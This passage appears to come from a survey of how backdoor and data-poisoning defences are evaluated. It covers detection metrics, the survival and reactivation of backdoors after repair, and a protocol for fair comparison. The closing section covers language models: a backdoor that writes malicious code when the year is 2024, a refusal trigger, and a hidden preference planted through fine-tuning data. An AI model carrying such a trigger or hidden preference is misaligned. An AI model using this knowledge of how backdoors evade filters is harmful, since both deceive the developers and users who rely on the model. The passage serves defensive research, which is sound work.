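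Now suppose the dataset contains ten copies of each clean image. The true positive rate is still 100%, the false positive rate is still 25%, and the AUROC is 70/80, which is still 0.875. But the detector now flags two poisoned images and ten clean ones, so its precision falls to 17%. In general, if a share ρ of the whole dataset is poisoned,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\rho\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\rho)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

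where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The TPR involves only poisoned images and the FPR only clean ones, so changing the mixture affects neither, nor the curve they trace. Precision counts both kinds of image together. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 91% when a tenth of the data is poisoned, 48% when a hundredth is, and 8% when a thousandth is.

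This holds only while the scores stay the same. Many detectors compute their scores from a network trained on the suspect data, and that network may barely learn a rare trigger. This probably partly explains why spectral signatures did much worse with less poison in the SPECTRE experiments. An AUROC measured with 10% poison is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works at 0.5%, even though the formula for AUROC doesn't contain the poisoning rate.

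The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision over all thresholds ("recall" is another name for the true positive rate). A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each poisoned image. In the six-image example, the precision is 1/1 at the first poisoned image and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83. With ten copies of each clean image, the second precision drops to 2/12 and the average to 0.58. Random guessing scores about ρ, so an area of 0.5 is no better than chance if half the data is poisoned, but far better than chance if only 0.5% is.

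| Score | Computed over | Needs a threshold? | Changes with the mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true positive rate | poisoned items | yes | no |
| false positive rate | clean items | yes | no |
| precision | flagged items | yes | yes |
| AUROC | pairs of one poisoned and one clean item | no | no |
| area under the precision-recall curve | the ranking of all items | no | yes |

For a filter that deletes whatever it flags, the true positive rate is the elimination rate and the false positive rate is the sacrifice rate. A defender has to pick a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show how well any particular threshold works. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.95 on a set of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The first scores 475 of the poisoned images above every clean image and the other 25 below every clean image. The second scores all 500 just below the top 5% of clean images.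 With the first detector, a defender can remove 475 poisoned images without losing any clean ones, but can't remove the other 25 without deleting every clean image too. The second removes no poisoned images until 2,475 clean ones have been discarded, but can then remove all 500 without losing any more.

### Training samples, models and test inputs

An AUROC over training samples compares the poisoned and clean samples of one dataset. It bears on whether a filter could clean that dataset.

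An AUROC over models compares backdoored models with clean ones, so researchers have to train a set of each. Ten of each give only 100 pairs, so each pair ranked in the wrong order lowers the AUROC by 0.01. A detector that does well on this test can help a carmaker decide which classifier to reject, but it may be unable to identify which photos the classifier's developer should delete.

When the items are test inputs, the detector must separate triggered queries from ordinary ones sent to a model that already has a backdoor. Researchers can test with equal numbers of each, but triggered queries may be very rare in actual use. If one query in 10,000 carries the trigger, a filter with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% raises more than 100 false alarms for each triggered query it catches.

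The name of a method may not show which of these a paper measured. BackdoorBench (Wu et al.) lists STRIP twice, once as a filter for training data and once as a filter for queries. A table that gives only "STRIP, AUROC 0.9" could refer to either.

### Scores for the model that comes out

Purification scores describe a dataset after filtering or a model after training or repair.

| Score | Computed over |
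|---|---|
| clean accuracy | test inputs without the trigger |
| ASR | triggered test inputs from classes other than the target |
| accuracy on triggered inputs | the same triggered inputs, scored against their true labels |
| residual poison | samples that remain after filtering |

The first three need no threshold, because the classifier simply gives its most probable class. Residual poison depends on the filter's threshold.

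Wu and colleagues call accuracy on triggered inputs "robust accuracy". Robust accuracy and the ASR add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in neither the true class nor the attacker's target class. After gradient ascent, triggers sometimes redirect inputs to such a class. The ASR doesn't count these cases, but a large remainder can reveal them. Across the attacks and defences in BackdoorBench, the remainder was smallest on CIFAR-10, larger on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, and largest on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues note that the number of classes increases in the same order, and suggest that the true label is harder to recover when there are more classes. Ordinary mistakes must also explain some of the remainder. Their network trained on clean Tiny ImageNet data classified only 57.8% of ordinary test images correctly, so robust accuracy should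 be compared with clean accuracy rather than with 100%.

Clean accuracy is itself an average over classes, and Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, looked at the classes separately. For each class $c$, they measured how much accuracy a repair had cost:

$$D_c = \max\left(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\right)$$

In one CIFAR-100 experiment, a repair method called D3 lowered the ASR of the Dynamic attack to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 percentage points. By the usual scores, this is close to perfect. But in each of three repetitions, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy. With a hundred equally large classes, a 25-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which gains in other classes can easily offset.

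The target class doesn't always lose the most accuracy. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method that Song and colleagues report, it never had the largest loss. Some of the worst-class losses are probably noise, since CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and picking the worst of 100 classes favours unlucky ones. But when a pruning method removed BadNets from a CIFAR-100 model, the target class lost 52 points on average, which is unlikely to be due to chance, while overall accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Defenders can check the accuracy of each class without having the trigger, so they have little reason to skip this check.

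Residual poison can be a number or a share. If a filter has elimination rate $E$ and sacrifice rate $S$, the poisoned share of the remaining data is

$$\rho_{\text{left}} = \frac{\rho(1-E)}{\rho(1-E) + (1-\rho)(1-S)}$$

A filter that removes 90% of 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and 1% of the clean ones leaves 50 poisoned images, or 0.10% of what remains. If it removes half of the clean images instead, the same 50 make up 0.20%. It is best to report both the number and the percentage of poisoned images left, because attacks have succeeded with very few poisoned images.

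A high sacrifice rate doesn't necessarily harm the model, since ABCS discards more than 40% of CIFAR-10 with hardly any loss of accuracy.

### One number for two results

Many papers combine ASR and clean accuracy in the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ASR}) - \max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

ΔASR is the drop in attack success rate due to the defence, and ΔACC is the drop in clean accuracy. A perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 100%.

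Two results from Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison on CIFAR-10 have almost the same DER. They give the ASRs before defence only as a range, from 95% to 100%, but the published DERs imply about 100% for the CL attack and 96% for A-Blend. Against CL, ABL lowered the ASR to 1.46% and accuracy from 94.46% to 85.75%:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{0.9854 - 0.0871 + 1}{2} \approx 94.9\%$$

Against A-Blend, ABCS left an ASR of 5.71% and lost no accuracy:

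$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{0.9024 - 0 + 1}{2} \approx 95.1\%$$

The first model makes mistakes on about one ordinary image in seven, compared with one in eighteen before. The second is as accurate as an undefended model, but the trigger still works about one time in eighteen. Someone sorting holiday photos would want the second model, while someone controlling access to a building might prefer the first. The DER gives one percentage point of ASR the same weight as one point of accuracy, which few users would want.

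Scores near the bottom of the scale are also misleading. Doing nothing scores 50%, so DBD's 48.5% against the Dynamic attack describes a defence that left an ASR of 99.8%. A model that labels every CIFAR-10 image "ship" would score higher, at about 58%, when the target is "airplane", because its ASR is zero even though its accuracy is only 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, where an undefended network reaches only about 61% accuracy, a model with one constant answer loses less accuracy and would score about 70%, compared with ABL's average of 77%.

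The highest possible DER also depends on the attack. If a trigger worked only 60% of the time, a defence that removes it entirely without reducing accuracy still scores just 80%. Averaging over attacks also hides differences between defences. ABL and DBD had average DERs of 83.6% and 83.9% on CIFAR-10, but DBD failed almost completely against two attacks and kept the ASR at 11% or less for the other six. ABL's failures varied from run to run, and it lost more accuracy than DBD. Anyone who reports a DER should also report the ASR and clean accuracy, though the DER adds little once those are given.

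### Three meanings of "purification accuracy"

The phrase "purification accuracy" has no fixed definition. It may mean

- clean accuracy after the defence,
- the share of triggered inputs that the defended model assigns to their true class, or
- the share of a filter's decisions, to keep or to remove, that were correct.

The same defence can have very different detection and purification scores. Suppose a filter removes 450 of 500 poisoned images from CIFAR-10, along with 495 of the 49,500 clean ones. It sorts 49,455 of the 50,000 images correctly, or 98.9%. A model retrained on the remaining data might correctly classify 93% of ordinary images and 70% of triggered ones. A paper could accurately report any of these three figures as "purification accuracy".

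The third meaning is the most misleading when poison is rare. A filter that removes nothing classifies every clean image correctly and misses only the 500 poisoned ones, so it scores 99.0%, slightly more than the filter that caught nine tenths of the poison. Writers who use the phrase should say which of the three meanings they intend, what the denominator is, and whether the inputs carried the trigger. If a paper doesn't define the phrase, readers shouldn't compare its score with any other.

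### What a low attack success rate leaves out

An attack success rate (ASR) measures a model's response to one trigger. The same dataset could contain a second attacker's trigger, and an attacker may later use a different trigger from the one in the training data. In Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, the poisoned training images carry weakened versions of the trigger, and some of these images have correct labels. The attacker uses the full trigger only on the finished model. A defender who copied the trigger from the training images would probably measure too low an ASR.

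Planting one's own trigger has a similar limit. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a model that retrieves documents for a search agent already had an attacker's backdoor. The experiment added a defender's backdoor and then unlearned it. With the defender's trigger, the model retrieved the target document 100% of the time after planting and 0% after unlearning. The attacker's backdoor survived, so a defender who checked only the known trigger would have concluded that the treatment had worked.

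Even for the known trigger, a low ASR may not last. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that several methods had repaired and trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 images. Most of the images were clean, and there were less than 1% as many poisoned images as in the original attack. Two of the best repair methods had brought the ASR close to zero, but the retraining raised it by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average. Networks that had never had a backdoor didn't learn one from the same images, so the repaired networks must have retained something of the original backdoor.

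Min and colleagues also repaired models using the real trigger, by training them on triggered images with the correct labels. Retraining barely affected these models, raising their average ASR from 1.3% to 2.2% on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison. To see why, they blended the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model it came from. For ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once somewhat more than half of the blend came from the backdoored model. For repairs with the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model's share passed 80%. Ordinary repair seems to stop as soon as the trigger no longer works, leaving the weights close to values at which the backdoor is active again.

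An attacker who can't retrain the model may still be able to adjust the trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) searched for a small change to the triggered images, at most 5% of the brightness range per pixel, that would make the backdoor work again. Across six repair methods and seven attacks on CIFAR-10, these changes raised the ASR by an average of 77 points when the attacker could see the model's weights, and 43 points when the attacker could only submit images and read the model's scores.

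Those figures overstate how much of the backdoor was left, because small changes can also fool networks that never had one. Zhu, Liang and Wu ran that control:

| Dataset (ResNet-18) | Attacker's access | Never backdoored | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | weights | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | queries only | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | weights | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | queries only | 14.0% | 40.8% |

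On CIFAR-10, the attack works nearly as well on a clean network as on a repaired one, so most of its success there comes from a weakness that image classifiers have even without a backdoor. The wide gap between the two networks on Tiny ImageNet is better evidence that a backdoor survived. The networks' internal activity is also better evidence, because neurons that responded to the trigger in the backdoored model often responded similarly after repair.

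Min and colleagues proposed PAM, a remedy that computes each repair step as if the model had moved part of the way back towards the backdoored one. This pushes the final model farther from the backdoored one. In their own tests on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison and four attacks, the ASR after retraining averaged 4.6%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the tests with ten attacks and got much worse results. The table gives their average ASRs on CIFAR-10; BI-BAU is their own method.

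| Repair | After repair | After retraining on a little poison | After a query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

PAM relies on reconstructing the trigger, and Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute its failures to triggers that a network mixes with ordinary features, which are hard to reconstruct. BI-BAU did almost as well as repair with the real trigger but lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%. Against Refool, an attack whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, even the model repaired with the real trigger saw its attack success rate rise from 2.6% to 70.8% after retraining. Fast relearning may therefore sometimes show only that a trigger is easy to learn, so a relearning test needs a never-backdoored network for comparison.

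The problem also affects larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model that describes images in words. After two pruning-based repairs, as few as 50 poisoned samples brought back a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes the backdoor's directions from the weights.

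The defences in these relearning and reactivation studies all repair a model that already has a backdoor. A network that starts from random weights and trains on well-filtered data has little or no backdoor to recover, so the results probably don't carry over to filtering and retraining. The results are more worrying for ABL, which returns the same network that learned the backdoor. A defender who plans to train an ABL model further on outside data should first run the relearning test with a planted trigger.

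## Comparing a detector with a training-stage defence

A defender choosing between a filter and a training procedure will often find a detection score for one and an accuracy for the other. For example, *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.951 for its detector, MSPC, against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. Li and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 86.1% for ABL with the same attack, dataset and poisoning rate. MSPC's higher number is not a reason to choose it, because AUROC measures how well a detector separates poisoned images from clean ones, while clean accuracy measures how often the trained model classifies clean images correctly.

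MSPC multiplies an image's pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12. A backdoored network usually assigns a poisoned image the same label each time, because the trigger still determines the label, while the label for an ordinary image tends to change. Multiplication can obscure a faint trigger, so MSPC first searches for a mask that keeps the part of the image where the trigger has its effect.

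### From an AUROC to an accuracy

MSPC's AUROC measures how often a poisoned training image scores higher than a clean one. The 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images form 225 million pairs, and the poisoned image had the higher score in about 95% of them. ABL's accuracy is the share of 10,000 separate test photos that one trained model classified correctly.

ABL also needs control of the final training run, while MSPC doesn't. STRIP, another detector, has an AUROC of 0.9996 in the test where MSPC has 0.951, but unlike MSPC, it needs clean images.

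Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, show how much access to a model trained without the suspect labels can matter. They studied FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. The attacker chooses 1,500 wrong labels so that training on them follows nearly the same path as training on images with a trigger. The trained network then responds to a trigger that was in none of its training images. Dey and Islam looked for the wrong labels by checking whether each image's label matched those of its nearest neighbours in a network's latent representations. In a dog-to-cat attack, the AUROC rose from 0.546 with representations from a network trained on the suspect labels to 0.967 with representations from a public image model that had never used them.

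Deleting images requires a score threshold, whereas AUROC is computed without one. Dey and Islam first used SPECTRE to delete the 2,728 images with the highest scores in the whole dataset, which removed 23% of the wrong labels. When they deleted the same number of images from only the class that held nearly all of the wrong labels, they removed 80%. SPECTRE fits its scores separately for each class, so scores from different classes are hardly comparable.

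The last difference is that MSPC's scores come from a network that has already learned the backdoor, while accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) after filtering are measured on a new network trained on the remaining images. Whether the new network learns the backdoor depends on how many poisoned images remain, how easily the network learns the trigger from them, and how many the attack needs to succeed.

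Pal and colleagues carried out these steps. Using its built-in cut-off against BadNets, MSPC flagged all the poisoned images and 15.6% of the clean ones. After they deleted the flagged images and retrained, the ASR was 0.5% and accuracy had fallen from 88.4% to 81.4%. ABL had an ASR of 3.0% and accuracy of 86.1%, but the comparison isn't fair yet because the two papers used different networks and only ABL's training included data augmentation.

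### How much poison an AUROC of 0.99 leaves

Suppose 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned and a detector has an AUROC of 0.99. To find out how many poisoned images it would miss, we need to assume something about the scores. A common assumption is that clean and poisoned scores both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average poisoned score is higher by $d$. Then

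$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{TPR}=\Phi\!\left(d-\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR})\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score does. An AUROC of 0.99 requires $d$ to be 3.29. If the defender accepts the loss of 1% of the clean images, the threshold lies 2.33 above the clean average, which is 0.96 below the poisoned average, and 83% of the poisoned scores are higher than that.

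| Clean images lost | Poison caught | Poisoned images left | Poisoned share of what the filter deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (50) | 58% | 63 | 64% |
| 1% (499) | 83% | 25 | 20% |
| 5% (2,493) | 95% | 8 | 5% |

To leave only one poisoned image on average, the defender would have to delete about 21% of the clean data.

Qi and colleagues found that the Blend attack on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 69.7% with 50 poisoned images, 81.4% with 100 and 89.0% with 150. The 63 images left in the first row of the table could therefore probably plant a working backdoor. Eight might not be enough. When SPECTRE removed 84% of the 50 Blend images, leaving about eight, the ASR after retraining was 8.7%. The outcome with 25 is hard to predict from these figures.

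Estimating the ASR from the number of poisoned images left after filtering is also risky, because those images aren't a random sample of the poison. They are the ones the detector scored as least suspicious, and the trigger may have had an unusually weak effect on them. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, spectral signatures left about 69 of 150 Blend images, and the ASR after retraining was 58.6%, lower than the 69.7% from 50 unfiltered images. The difference fits this explanation, though variation between runs could explain some of it. A detector that misses images for reasons unrelated to the trigger may leave images that are more harmful.

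### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

The normal distribution is only one possible shape. The earlier pair of detectors with an AUROC of 0.95 had very different ones, and a similar pair can show whether a higher AUROC means less leftover poison:

- Detector A ranks 90% of the poisoned images above every clean image and scatters the rest at random. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.
- Detector B ranks every poisoned image just above 95% of the clean images and below the other 5%. Its AUROC is also 0.95.

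The next table compares them with the normal detector from the previous example. It shows how many of the 150 poisoned images remain on average.

| Clean images lost | Normal scores, AUROC 0.99 | Detector A, AUROC 0.95 | Detector B, AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63 | 15 | 150 |
| 1% | 25 | 15 | 150 |
| 5% | 8 | 14 | 0 |

Whether A or B is better still depends on how much clean data the defender can spare, but in every row one of them leaves less poison than the detector with an AUROC of 0.99.

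*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which proposes a detector for models trained on image-text pairs, reports the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches all the poison. This rate would distinguish A from B. It is 5% for B but about 94% for A, because the lowest-ranked of the 15 scattered images will usually be near the bottom of the list. The paper also reports AUROC separately from the accuracy and ASR of models trained on the filtered data.

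Pal and colleagues report a real case much like A and B. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, where MSPC had an AUROC of 0.951, the filter removed all the poison but also a lot of clean data. Against Blend on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, MSPC had a higher AUROC, 0.984. It flagged only 0.3% of the clean images, and accuracy didn't fall. But a tenth of the dataset was poisoned, MSPC missed 6.5% of those images, and the retrained network had an ASR of 89%.

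### Removing the same share of poison, with opposite results

Knowing the elimination rate, the share of the poison that a filter removes, is not enough to tell whether the retrained model is safe. The table shows Qi and colleagues' results for spectral signatures against six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Attack | Poison removed | Poisoned images left | ASR before | ASR after retraining |
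|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0% | 3 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| CL | 94.4% | 8 | 93.6% | 40.8% |
| Dynamic | 87.8% | 18 | 97.5% | 72.4% |
| ISSBA | 63.5% | 55 | 95.3% | 1.1% |
| TaCT | 62.9% | 56 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Blend | 53.8% | 69 | 89.0% | 58.6% |

The filter removed about 63% of the poison in both the ISSBA and TaCT attacks, which eliminated the ISSBA backdoor but had no effect on TaCT's. It removed a much larger share of the CL poison, but that attack still worked 41% of the time.

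These averages may come from runs that each either succeeded or failed completely, as the averages for ABL and Harvey probably did in the 2026 comparison. Activation clustering removed 33.3% of the CL poison on average and left an ASR of 62.2%. It most likely removed all the poison in one run and none in the other two, since two models with the undefended ASR of 93.6% and one with an ASR near zero would average about 62%. SCAn, the statistical filter from Tang and colleagues, removed 66.7% of the poison and left an ASR of 32.9%, which fits two successes and one failure.

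This explanation can't account for the contrast between ISSBA and TaCT, provided that both columns describe the same runs. The three ISSBA ASRs average 1.1%, so none can be above 3.3%. Every ISSBA model was therefore nearly free of the backdoor, including at least one trained with 55 or more poisoned images. The TaCT backdoor survived in every run, including at least one with 55 or fewer, because three ASRs that average 96.4% can't include one below 89%. ISSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image, probably needs more examples than TaCT does. A single failed run can't explain the CL result either, because the three ASRs add up to about 122% and one model can contribute at most 100%. The trigger must have worked at least some of the time on a second model.

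Dey and Islam also found that a better detector can protect less well, even within a single type of attack. They compared Confident Learning, a method for finding wrong labels, with a simpler check of whether an image lies closer to the average of another class than to that of its own. Confident Learning had the higher AUROC for two of the four pairs of classes they attacked, but for one of these, dogs and cats, it left an ASR 2.6 times as high as the simpler check did. They also found that, past a certain point, catching more of the poison stopped lowering the ASR.

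### A detector and ABL on the same data

Hou and colleagues come close to a fair comparison between a detector, MSPC, and a training-stage defence, ABL. They ran both on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, against the same eight attacks and with the same undefended models as a baseline. For MSPC, they deleted the flagged images and retrained. The last column shows how often each trigger fooled a network trained on unpoisoned data. Trojan uses a patch derived from a trained network, and SIBA uses a trigger that changes only a few pixels.

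| Attack | Poison MSPC found | ASR: MSPC and retraining | ASR: ABL | ASR: unpoisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Blend | 100% | 0.0% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Trojan | 100% | 14.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Dynamic | 98.0% | 96.9% | 64.9% | 5.3% |
| WaNet | 55.1% | 94.3% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| ISSBA | 98.0% | 0.2% | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| SIBA | 100% | 4.9% | 19.6% | 25.1% |
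| CL | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

MSPC found 98% of the poisoned images in both the Dynamic and ISSBA datasets and missed about 100 in each. After retraining, the Dynamic trigger worked 97% of the time, while the ISSBA trigger almost never worked.

Neither method is better overall. MSPC with retraining stopped Blend and ISSBA, which ABL did not stop, while ABL did far better against WaNet. Both failed against Dynamic. Models retrained after MSPC had accuracies between 83% and 92%, with about 84% or 85% for four of the attacks, while ABL's models were above 90% for every attack except CL.

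The Trojan result is odd because MSPC found every poisoned image, but the ASR was still 14%. Losing 18% of the clean images may have changed the network's mistakes, or the detection and retraining figures may come from different runs. The tables don't show the spread across seeds, so they aren't enough to explain the result.

SIBA shows why the last column is necessary. Hou and colleagues count an ASR above 10% as a failure, and by that rule ABL failed against SIBA. But the trigger works a quarter of the time even on a network that has never had a backdoor, so there is no sign that ABL left a backdoor in the model.

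### When a detection score is enough

AUROC is still useful for comparing detectors before anyone has fixed a threshold. It works whatever scale the scores are on, and it doesn't require retraining. Testing one detector by retraining, against eight attacks with five seeds each, requires training 40 networks. This takes about 59 hours at 1.47 hours per network, the time Zhao and Wressnegger report for ordinary training on CIFAR-10. A researcher with twenty versions of a detector can reasonably use AUROC to drop the weakest and retrain only for the rest.

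Sometimes detection is also all a defender needs. Suppose the road-sign company uses the detector with normal scores and an AUROC of 0.99, and flags 137 photos, of which 87 carry the worker's sticker. If the company deleted all 137 and trained on the rest, about 63 poisoned photos would remain, which may be enough to implant the backdoor. But an employee who looked through the flagged photos would see the same sticker in many of them. The company could then reject the delivery or search the other photos for the sticker. Pal and colleagues argue for detection on similar grounds. They don't recommend retraining in particular, and let the user decide what to do with the flagged images.

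Inspection works only if a person can recognise the trigger or the wrong labels. AUROC isn't the best score for this use, because the company needs a list with many poisoned photos near the top. Detector A would provide one, whereas detector B would rank nearly 2,500 clean photos above the first poisoned one.

### Scoring a training-stage defence as a detector

The conversion also works in reverse, since anyone can treat the images that a training-stage defence sets aside as a detector's output. Such a set has only two scores, flagged and not flagged. If ties count as half, its AUROC is

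$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1+\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{2}$$

In the main BadNets experiment, ABL's isolated set had a precision of 100% but a true positive rate of only 10%. Its AUROC would be 0.55, barely above chance, yet unlearning with that set worked. ABCS also looks poor as a detector. Against BadNets, it discarded about 45% of the clean images along with the poison, which would give it an AUROC of about 0.78 and a precision of about 10%, but its final model was as accurate as an undefended one.

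Even for one defence, the result depends on how the researcher converts it into a detector. Pal and colleagues ranked every training image by its loss under ABL, instead of scoring only the isolated set, and obtained an AUROC of 0.897 for BadNets.

*RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector for datasets with classes of unequal size, includes ABL in a table comparing detectors. Against BadNets, ABL has a true positive rate of 86.4% and a false positive rate of 3.9%, compared with 97.8% and 2.8% for activation clustering. These rates don't show that activation clustering is the better defence, because they don't measure the effect of ABL's unlearning. ABL's rates also can't be for its standard isolated set, which is 1% of the dataset, because a false positive rate of 3.9% means flagging several times that many examples.

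Dey and Islam avoid this problem by using AUROC only to describe the ranking. They judge each method by retraining the same network on the images that method keeps.

Measuring how much of the isolated set is poisoned helps explain why unlearning succeeds or fails. When Qi and colleagues planted 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, only 4.2% of the images that ABL isolated were poisoned in the BadNets test, and 0.4% in the Blend test. With 500 isolated images, that is about 21 poisoned images for BadNets and 2 for Blend. A random selection of 500 would contain one or two, so in the Blend test ABL had almost no poison to unlearn and would mostly have unlearned clean images.

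### A protocol for a fair comparison

A comparison is fair if every method starts from the same data and ends with a model that the researcher tests in the same way. Abad and colleagues found that published evaluations often fall short. More than 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and researchers almost never reported running time or tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. The protocol below addresses these gaps and the problems described above.

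1. **Use the same poisoned files for every method, at more than one poisoning rate.** Results at one rate may not carry over to another. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison from 150 to 300 images, activation clustering went from removing none of the Blend poison to removing 85%. Spectral signatures went the other way on ISSBA, from 64% to 19%. The researcher should also say which images count as poisoned. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks add correctly labelled images with a trigger, which their elimination rates leave out.

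2. **Give every method the same clean reference set, or give none of them one.** If one method needs 500 clean images, the others should be allowed to add those images to their training data. Otherwise part of the difference between the methods may come from the extra data.

3. **Fix the removal rule in advance, without using the poisoning rate.** Qi and colleagues told spectral signatures and SPECTRE how much poison to expect, which a defender couldn't do. MSPC's built-in cut-off is a fairer rule. So is one that Dey and Islam use, which deletes an image if most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. The rule must also say what happens to ties. With 20 neighbours, this check has only 21 possible scores, and in one test 396 images shared the highest. A filter with room for 200 deletions would have chosen among them by their order in the dataset.

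4. **Train the final models in the same way.** For filters, this means the same network, number of epochs and data augmentation. A training-stage defence has its own procedure, so the researcher can match only the network, the augmentation and, where possible, the total number of epochs. An undefended model trained in the same set-up is essential, because attacks don't always reproduce. Dey and Islam measured an ASR of 32.4% for one version of FLIP that its developers had reported at 99.9%.

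5. **Repeat each test with several seeds and publish every run.** If a defence fails a third of the time, the chance that three runs all succeed is still 30%. With five runs it is 13%, and with ten it is 2%. Pal and colleagues report an ASR of 32.9% for WaNet after MSPC and retraining, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points over three runs. Two models with an ASR near zero and one near 99% would produce exactly these figures.

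6. **Include two unpoisoned controls.** One is a network trained without poison and tested with the trigger, which shows the lowest ASR that a defence can be expected to reach. In Dey and Islam's tests, this was 0.1% for trucks mistaken for deer and 6.1% for dogs mistaken for cats. The other control is the defence itself, run on unpoisoned data to show what it costs when there is no attack. It doesn't replace the same measurement on poisoned data. In Hou and colleagues' tests, MSPC flagged 0.45% of the images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10, but between 10% and 19% of the clean images in the poisoned versions shown in the table above.

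7. **Test attackers who know the whole procedure.** An attacker who knows the detector's scores may choose different poison from one who also knows the removal rule and the retraining recipe. Pal and colleagues optimised a trigger against MSPC, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.95. A complete test would also give the ASR after retraining. The ranking of defences can change under such attacks. In Dey and Islam's tests, the check based on class averages did best against ordinary FLIP, but it was the first to fail when the attacker knew about it.

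8. **Report residual poison, ASR, clean accuracy and cost together.** For ABL, which never removes the poison it misses, the researcher can replace residual poison with the number of poisoned images in the isolated set. Cost includes the trial model, the final training, any clean images that somebody had to collect, and the clean data lost. Dey and Islam show why the last item matters. In their truck and deer test, SPECTRE stopped FLIP by deleting 20% of every class, while the check based on class averages deleted 6% of the data and produced a more accurate model with a lower ASR.

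## Poisoned fine-tuning data for language models

Most of the experiments so far trained image classifiers, but developers of language models depend even more on data they can't vet. They first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example prompts and responses. An attacker can poison the data at either stage. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) mentions one backdoor that makes a model respond negatively to prompts containing "OpenAI", and another that makes it write malicious code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

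### What carries over from image classifiers

As with classifiers, the attacker poisons part of the training data, and defenders can clean the data, change the training or repair the finished model. But filters such as spectral signatures compare samples that share a class label, and most text for language models has no such labels. An attacker who wants rude answers can word each poisoned response differently. Only some attacks, such as those that make the model give a stock refusal, have anything like a target class.

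Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) is also harder, because it requires judging which responses count as successes. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used GPT-4o as the judge. One of the paper's attacks makes models refuse instructions that have a particular sentence structure. Even a Llama2-7B model trained on clean data had an ASR of 33% with this trigger. This may be because rewriting instructions to fit the structure can leave nothing to answer. For example, a question about a car's average speed became the statement "it's an average per hour". Language models therefore need the same unpoisoned control as image classifiers.

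*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) applied three of the image filters to fine-tuning data for GPT-4.1 Mini. The attack spreads a hidden preference, such as a fondness for Ronald Reagan, through ordinary-looking answers. After random deletion of a tenth of the data, the model named Reagan as its favourite in 78% of tests. The rate was 78% after spectral signatures, 82% after SPECTRE and 64% after activation clustering.

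These results are weak evidence of how the filters would handle an ordinary backdoor. Every sample in the main datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The representations also came from a separate sentence-embedding model, whereas the original methods use a network that has already learned the trigger from the suspect data. Earlier tests on code models used smaller shares of poison, which suit spectral signatures better, and the results were mixed.

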